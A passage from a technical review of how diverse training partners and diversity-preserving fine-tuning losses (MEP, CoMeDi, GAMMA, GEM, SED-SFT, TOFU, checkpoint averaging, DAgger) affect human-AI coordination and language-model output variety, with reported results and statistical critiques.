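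*Trajectory diversity* adds an explicit diversity objective. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe it as rewarding the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' trajectories. If $P_i$ is the distribution of games that partner $i$ plays with its own copy, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions, the basic objective is

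$$\max_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\mu_i,\mu_i) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(P_i,\bar P)$$

Before weighting by $\alpha$, the diversity term is zero if all partners play the same games and $\ln n$ if no two partners ever play the same game.

Zhao, Song and colleagues propose maximum entropy population training, or MEP, which compares single actions instead of whole games. Let $\bar\mu(a \mid s)$ be the population's average probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Each partner earns the game's reward plus $-\alpha\log\bar\mu(a \mid s)$, so it gains more from actions that the population rarely takes. On average, the bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the average policy, which has two parts:

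$$H(\bar\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\mu_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(\mu_i,\bar\mu)$$

The first part measures how random each partner is, and the second measures how much the partners differ. If one partner always walks clockwise and another always walks anticlockwise, the population's entropy is $\ln 2$. It is also $\ln 2$ if both choose a direction at random at every step, although neither then has a convention for the agent to learn. At the two highest values of $\alpha$ tested in one kitchen, the population's entropy was 1.79, the maximum for six actions, so the population as a whole chose about equally among all six in nearly every state, even where most were useless.

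When the agent trains with this population, it practises more often with the partners it does worst with. The method ranks the $n$ partners from easiest (1) to hardest ($n$) and picks the partner ranked $k$ with probability proportional to $k^\beta$. With five partners and $\beta = 1$, the hardest appears in a third of the games and the easiest in one in 15.

When paired with real people, MEP scored higher on average than self-play, trajectory diversity and Fictitious Co-Play, and about the same as two people playing together. Zhao, Song and colleagues reused the self-play results from Carroll and colleagues' study but don't report comparing MEP with that study's clone-trained agent. They also ran Fictitious Co-Play with ten seeds instead of 32. The test therefore supports MEP over other small populations but doesn't show whether it is better than training with cloned human partners.

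### Differences that don't affect the partner

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that such objectives can reward trivial differences. Suppose two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way but walk to the pot by different routes. Their trajectories differ, yet the cooks could swap partners and still make as many soups. An agent that practises with both pairs learns little more than it would from one. Mutual-information terms such as InfoGAIL's have a similar weakness.

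Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one after another and penalises each new one for playing well with any earlier one:

$$\max_{\mu_n}\; J(\mu_n,\mu_n) - \alpha\max_{i<n} J(\mu_n,\mu_i)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a partner that scores 100 with its copy and 90 with an earlier partner has an objective value of 10, compared with 60 for one that scores 80 with its copy and 20 with the earlier partner.

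A partner can also earn a high value through sabotage. It might put a plate in an odd place at the start, cooperate if the other player picks it up, and ruin the game otherwise. CoMeDi discourages such "handshakes" by starting some training games with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing. The partner then plays on with its own copy and earns points for cooperating, so a missed handshake is no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded.

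In a user study, Sarkar and colleagues found that CoMeDi outperformed self-play and a method based on differences in action probabilities. They left imitation-based agents out of the main comparison because those need human data.

### Generative partner models

A fixed population contains only so many partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead train a model that can generate new ones. Their method, GAMMA, compresses a recorded game $\tau$ into a latent code $z$ of 16 numbers, and a second network predicts the player's actions from $z$ and the history $h_t$. Training minimises

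$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t) + \beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau),\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes. The first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that drawing a random code produces a plausible new partner. The recorded games can come from people, artificial partners or both. If some are human, GAMMA can draw codes near those of the human games.

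Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. Counter Circuit offers several ways to share the work and is the hardest of the original five kitchens in this respect. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomato soup. The table shows average scores for seven of the agents.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 34 |
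| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| Cloned human | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, human games | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, MEP games | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA, MEP and human games | 91 | 93 |

The cloned human was a better training partner than all three populations in the second kitchen, but not in the first. It beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of Strouse and colleagues' result, although Liang and colleagues used only eight seeds. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes. Mixing the onion and tomato strategies can permanently ruin a soup, and CoMeDi's training discouraged populations with both kinds of partner. GAMMA with both sources of data had the highest average in each kitchen, but its lead over the clone-trained agent wasn't statistically significant in the second.

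Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, choose the codes instead of drawing them at random. In their method, GOAT, an adversary searches for the code whose partner $\mu_z$ gives the agent the greatest *regret*:

$$\max_z\; \big[J(\mu_z,\mu_z) - J(\pi,\mu_z)\big]$$

Regret is a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent, so a partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be positive. An adversary that only minimised the agent's score found partners like this. The generative model stays fixed throughout, which makes it hard for the adversary to invent sabotage that wasn't in the recorded games.

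In tests with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit it didn't differ significantly from MEP or from GAMMA trained on MEP games. It beat a clone-trained agent in both kitchens, but Chaudhary and colleagues didn't compare it with the version of GAMMA that combines human and artificial data. Some of their p-values are as small as $10^{-181}$, which a few dozen independent games could hardly produce. They probably treated related measurements as independent, so the differences may be less certain than the p-values suggest.

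In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), agents trained in varied kitchen layouts did better with a model cloned from human play when their scores, rather than regret, guided the training. This held in all five test kitchens.

### PopGen and the size of the population

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) takes the criticism of trivial differences further by defining partners in words. A language model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who only takes onions to the pot, then selects the best and turns each into a short program that plays the game. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and the first model revises the code if it doesn't. The measure of diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of the descriptions, so two routes to the same pot shouldn't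 count as two strategies.

Agents trained with these partners had the highest average scores in Overcooked and three other cooperative tasks, but in Overcooked and one of the other tasks their error bars overlapped with CoMeDi's. The test partners were all scripted programs, not people, and the comparison didn't include an agent trained with a clone.

Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of different partners in the Overcooked population from one to eight, using copies to fill the rest of the eight places. With one or two different partners, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The average score rose by 34% when they added the fourth partner and then levelled off, as did the diversity of the descriptions. Overcooked has only a few subtasks to divide and the test used only four partners, so a richer task might need many more different partners in training.

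A plateau can also mean that the agent isn't making full use of its partners. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single agent trained with a large population tends to learn a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. They instead group partners that play well together, train a specialist for each group, and choose a specialist during the game by predicting what the partner intends to do. (SMERL's robot also chooses among several solutions, but by trying each one.) As the population grew from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, both the single agent and the specialists improved, but the specialists improved more. These tests also used only artificial partners.

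### What varied partners show about imitation

These studies give good evidence that training with varied partners reduces overfitting to one partner's habits. They give much weaker evidence about imitation, because the agents learn mainly from the game's score and the variety is in their surroundings. The method is therefore more like recording demonstrations in more kitchens than adding a diversity term to a cloning loss. CoMeDi's final agent is trained with a behaviour cloning term, but it learns to copy the artificial partners, not people.

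Carroll and colleagues used a model cloned from human play as the agent. Paired with the second clone, it generally did better than the self-play agent and worse than the agent trained with a clone. They didn't test whether a diversity objective would have improved the cloned model.

The closest comparison is between two rows of Liang and colleagues' table that use only human games. Replacing the single cloned partner with a generative model, which can represent several styles of play, raised the score from 54 to 60 in one kitchen and lowered it from 85 to 78 in the other, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Even this comparison is between two ways of modelling the agent's partner, and neither model was trained with a reward for varied behaviour.

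## Diversity terms in the fine-tuning of language models

Research on language models tests what the cooperative-game studies leave out, a diversity term in the cloning loss itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on example answers, and it is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

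Language-model researchers usually call this loss *cross-entropy*. The observation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and a rollout is one answer that the model generates on its own.

Fine-tuning a language model avoids some of the difficulties of training a robot. The model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match an example exactly, and the log-loss theory described earlier applies directly. It assigns each token its own probability, so it doesn't average two good answers into a bad one, as the squared-error policy did with the two routes round the bowl. The text so far is also the whole state, so there are no hidden properties like the cup's weight and no physics to predict. But fine-tuned models still lose modes, and this kind of overfitting is barely visible when each model gets only one attempt at each problem.

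### One try and several tries

Suppose two models each solve 50% of a set of maths problems on one try. The first has an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on every try, while the second always solves the same half and always fails the other half. With four tries per problem, the first model solves $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 50%.

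If a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$ on one try, its chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. Researchers call the average of this chance over all problems *pass@k*. It matters when something, such as a program's test suite, can pick out the right answer.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Dang, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned small models on maths problems and sampled 100 answers to each test problem. As training went on, the chance that a single answer was correct kept rising, but the chance that at least one of many answers was correct peaked early and then fell. Success rates on individual problems were moving toward 0 or 1, like those of the second model in the example. The models' answers to any one problem increasingly followed the same sequence of arithmetic steps.

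Dang and colleagues prove a bound that links the two measures:

$$\text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}$$

The average and the variance are across problems. With four tries, the bound is 94% for the coin-toss model, which is exact, and 75% for the other model, which is loose. Even so, the bound shows how pass@k can fall while the average error decreases.

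Narrowing could also limit later reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only answers that the model produces. Dang and colleagues analysed a simplified case with several equally good actions. Training kept only one of them unless it included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, in which case the good actions kept their starting proportions. Neither version recovered variety that the policy had already lost.

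Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning made answers less varied in models from six families. They scored, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the wording of different answers to the same short prompt overlapped. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score for one 12-billion-parameter model rose from 12.7 to 44.5, but a judge model rated its answers as better. The training data seem to matter as well as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found that the diversity produced by the same training method varied with the data.

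### GEM and entropy regularisation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trace the loss of diversity to how cross-entropy changes the network's scores for each token. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example answer contains the third. One training step raises the third token's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" is also acceptable. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores in these directions until the example token has a probability of 1.

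Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), calculates the step from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities:

$$q(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)^{1/\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Suppose the example token has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1. Cross-entropy raises the example token's score and lowers the alternative's, both in proportion to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the main experiments, the sharpened probabilities are about 0.96 and 0.04, so GEM's step is less than half as large, and its reductions to the alternative's score shrink sooner.

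Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal solution of this procedure is the same as that of an objective with an explicit diversity term. If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the data, GEM's solution minimises

$$D_{KL}(\pi, p) - \gamma H(\pi), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\beta} - 1$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The solution is proportional to $p^\beta$, which is flatter than the data. If 90% of example answers use one token and 10% use another, GEM aims for about 82% and 18%.

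Raising the sampling *temperature* at run time flattens a model's token probabilities in the same way, without changing the training. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM's ideal solution is the same as that of ordinary training followed by sampling at a temperature of $1/\beta$, here about 1.43. Real fine-tuning stops long before either method reaches its ideal solution, so the results can still differ.

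In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, GEM raised average output entropy from 0.42 to 0.76. On programming problems, success with 100 tries rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while success on direct generation stayed nearly the same, at 32.6% compared with 32.7%. GEM also reduced forgetting. Across six general tests, the model lost an average of 0.3 points during fine-tuning with GEM, compared with 1.5 with cross-entropy.

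### Encouraging variety only at some tokens

In a calculation such as 5 × 3 = 15, the last number has no good alternative. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore add a diversity term only at positions where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a low combined probability. If $p_t$ is the probability of the example token at position $t$, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log p_t + \lambda\, M_t\,\big(p_t - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

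where $M_t$ is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments. The added term pulls $p_t$ towards one half.

With this weight, the pull is never strong enough to reverse cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss at a selected position is

$$-\frac{1}{p_t} + 2p_t - 1 = -\frac{(2p_t+1)(1-p_t)}{p_t}$$

which is negative for every $p_t$ below 1. Training on a single example therefore still pushes the token's probability towards 1, but more slowly once it has passed one half. At 0.9, the push is 28% as strong as with cross-entropy alone.

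Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on maths problems and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on eight maths benchmarks. DFT, a rival method, gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

| Fine-tuning method | Qwen 7B, before RL | Qwen 7B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
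| Cross-entropy | 43.33 | 56.00 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| DFT | 54.24 | 55.36 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| GEM | 40.89 | 55.46 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| SED-SFT, term at every token | 42.24 | 56.60 | 21.48 | 35.10 |
| SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

SED-SFT scored slightly below cross-entropy before reinforcement learning, but 1.20 and 2.06 points above it afterwards. DFT had the highest scores before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards, and in a test with Llama its answers were the most alike. This fits the idea that when fine-tuning narrows the range of a model's answers, there are fewer different answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

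More varied answers didn't always bring higher scores, though. GEM's answers were also more varied than cross-entropy's, but it scored lower on both models. SED-SFT's gain of 2.06 points came from the best of six settings, which were compared on the same benchmarks. Two of the other settings did worse than cross-entropy, and two were within 0.1 points of it. Chen and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs, so the smaller gain on Qwen could be due to chance.

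### Giving rare tokens more weight

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a loss called TOFU (tempered focal), which combines GEM with extra weight for tokens the model finds unlikely. They argue that fine-tuned models lose variety by forgetting what they learned in pretraining and by neglecting rare patterns in the new examples. GEM addresses the forgetting. For the rare patterns, they multiply each token's training step by

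$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the example token and $\gamma$ is now the strength of the weighting. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is about 1.16 for a token with a probability of 0.2 and 0.03 for one with 0.9. The less likely token therefore counts about 40 times as much, before the GEM part of the loss.

TOFU gave the most varied answers among the methods that kept the writing usable. λ-PR scored higher for variety, but the judge rated its text much lower, often below the original model's.

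The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. In each entry, the first number is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in several tries, and the number in brackets is the average success rate of a single try.

| Benchmark | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% (54.2%) | 83.2% (59.0%) | 86.0% (53.8%) |
| Minerva | 30.9% (15.1%) | 34.9% (15.1%) | 38.6% (14.7%) |
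| GSM8K | 81.7% (60.1%) | 76.2% (61.5%) | 88.0% (46.8%) |

On GSM8K, models trained with TOFU solved more problems when given several tries, but any single answer was correct much less often. This helps someone who can check every answer but hurts someone who reads only the first. Across three models and three benchmarks, TOFU beat cross-entropy in all nine comparisons with several tries but did worse in eight of the nine with a single try. GEM had the opposite effect on GSM8K, where all three models did better with one try and worse with several. Klypa and Cherednichenko haven't tested how TOFU affects later reinforcement learning.

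### Averaging two checkpoints

Dang and colleagues get more variety without any diversity term. They take an early checkpoint with parameters $\theta_0$ and a later one with parameters $\theta_t$, and average the two:

$$\theta = \tfrac12\theta_0 + \tfrac12\theta_t$$

The early checkpoint gives more varied answers, the later one is more accurate on a single try, and the averaged model combines both strengths. On grade-school maths problems, the averaged model's success with one try and with many tries kept rising as the later checkpoint trained longer. When a second model chose the best of several answers to harder problems, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

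Averaging the checkpoints improved both terms in the pass@k bound. A higher temperature made success rates more even across problems, which helps with many tries, but lowered the average success rate. Most of these experiments used models with only 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, and the main comparisons were with temperature and early stopping, not with GEM. Still, averaging takes almost no extra work if a team has saved its checkpoints, so it is a sensible baseline for any new diversity loss.

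### Models that are too varied

All these methods assume that a fine-tuned model is too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that it can also be too varied. They compare how often two answers to the same prompt agree. If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the population that the model should imitate and $q$ is the model's, their *collision ratio* is

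$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, two of its samples match 82% of the time, so $R = 1.64$ and the model is too uniform. If people split 90 to 10 and the model splits evenly, $R = 0.61$ and the model is too varied. GEM's ideal solution for the 90 to 10 split in the earlier example has an $R$ of about 0.86.

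Cross-entropy has no built-in tendency towards either error. Let $b$ be the difference between the model's average probabilities over many training runs and the true ones, and $V$ the total variance between runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p^\top b}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

The first two terms in the numerator make the model look too uniform, but the third can be negative and outweigh them. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of agreement differs from the population's by at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}(p,q)}$, so a model that imitates the population closely enough must have nearly the right amount of variety.

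They tested this by fine-tuning four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small datasets could move the ratio further from 1. One model began close to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey early in fine-tuning, and then recovered. With computer programs written by people, two models began too varied and two too uniform, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the right level.

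A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If people split 90 to 10, a model that splits 10 to 90 also has a ratio of 1. The surveys also supplied many people's answers to each question, whereas an ordinary fine-tuning set may have only one answer per prompt. For a maths problem, the goal is to give a correct answer, not to match a population's spread of answers.

The result changes how to read the earlier evidence of narrowing. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared fine-tuned models with the original ones, not with the spread of answers in the training data, so some of the lost variety may have been text that the examples correctly taught the models not to write.

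### DAgger for language agents

A language model that works as an agent runs commands and reads their results, so its errors can compound as a robot's do. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies DAgger to this problem. The state is the whole history of the agent's actions and their results. At each turn, either the student model or a larger teacher model acts, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks as training goes on. The teacher also labels every turn, so the method needs no human labels.

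The student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned to fix bugs in real software. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such fixes, for the 466 of its 500 tasks that Li, Qiang and colleagues could run.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
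| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities. The student's early runs often fail before they reach anything useful, whereas in DAgger the teacher can step in. On 466 tasks, two equally good models could differ by up to about 5.6 points by chance if their results were independent. The 8B student's gain over supervised fine-tuning is larger than 5.6 points, and the 4B student's gain is slightly smaller than that.

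A second measurement suggests the same cause as in robots. In states that the student reached by itself, supervised fine-tuning first brought its token probabilities closer to the teacher's, but they moved apart again with more training, whereas with DAgger they stayed close. DAgger's gain came from training on the student's own states, without any reward for varied answers.

### Memorised rules and unfamiliar tasks

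The tests of GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU measure variety of answers, success with several tries, retained knowledge and later training on maths. Other experiments change the task after fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and a navigation task based on real streets. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new values. The navigation commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right".

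Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rules. In the text version of the navigation task, it lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. In the text version of the card game, supervised fine-tuning lowered success from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it from the same starting point to 15.0%. Chu and colleagues still needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning.

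Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a shortcut behind such failures. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the prompt renamed the moves. But when the prompt gave the new names and the scoring program still accepted the old ones, success was at least 90%. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to ignore the instructions, which never changed in training.

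Lin, Sang and colleagues diversified the training data by replacing the puzzle's four commands with random words in every example and explaining the words in the prompt. Success with new command names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. The random words didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, one model's success fell from 19% to 9%. Adding written reasoning to the varied examples raised it to 40%, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reasoning came from another model that had already trained on the same puzzle with reinforcement learning.

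Short training can also make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model improved at maths but gained little on some other tasks and got worse on others. After eight passes, its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Performance on several unfamiliar tasks fell before it recovered. Weaker models gained little and mostly learned to write longer answers. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

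The range of problems mattered less than whether the examples included long reasoning. Training on long reasoning from a single arithmetic game raised the 14-billion-parameter model's science score to 53.0%, while training on varied maths problems without long reasoning raised it to only 48.3%. Reasoning can also vary too much. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared examples from two teacher models and found that the set with the lower training loss led to worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Removing examples whose reasoning often branched in new directions improved generalisation.
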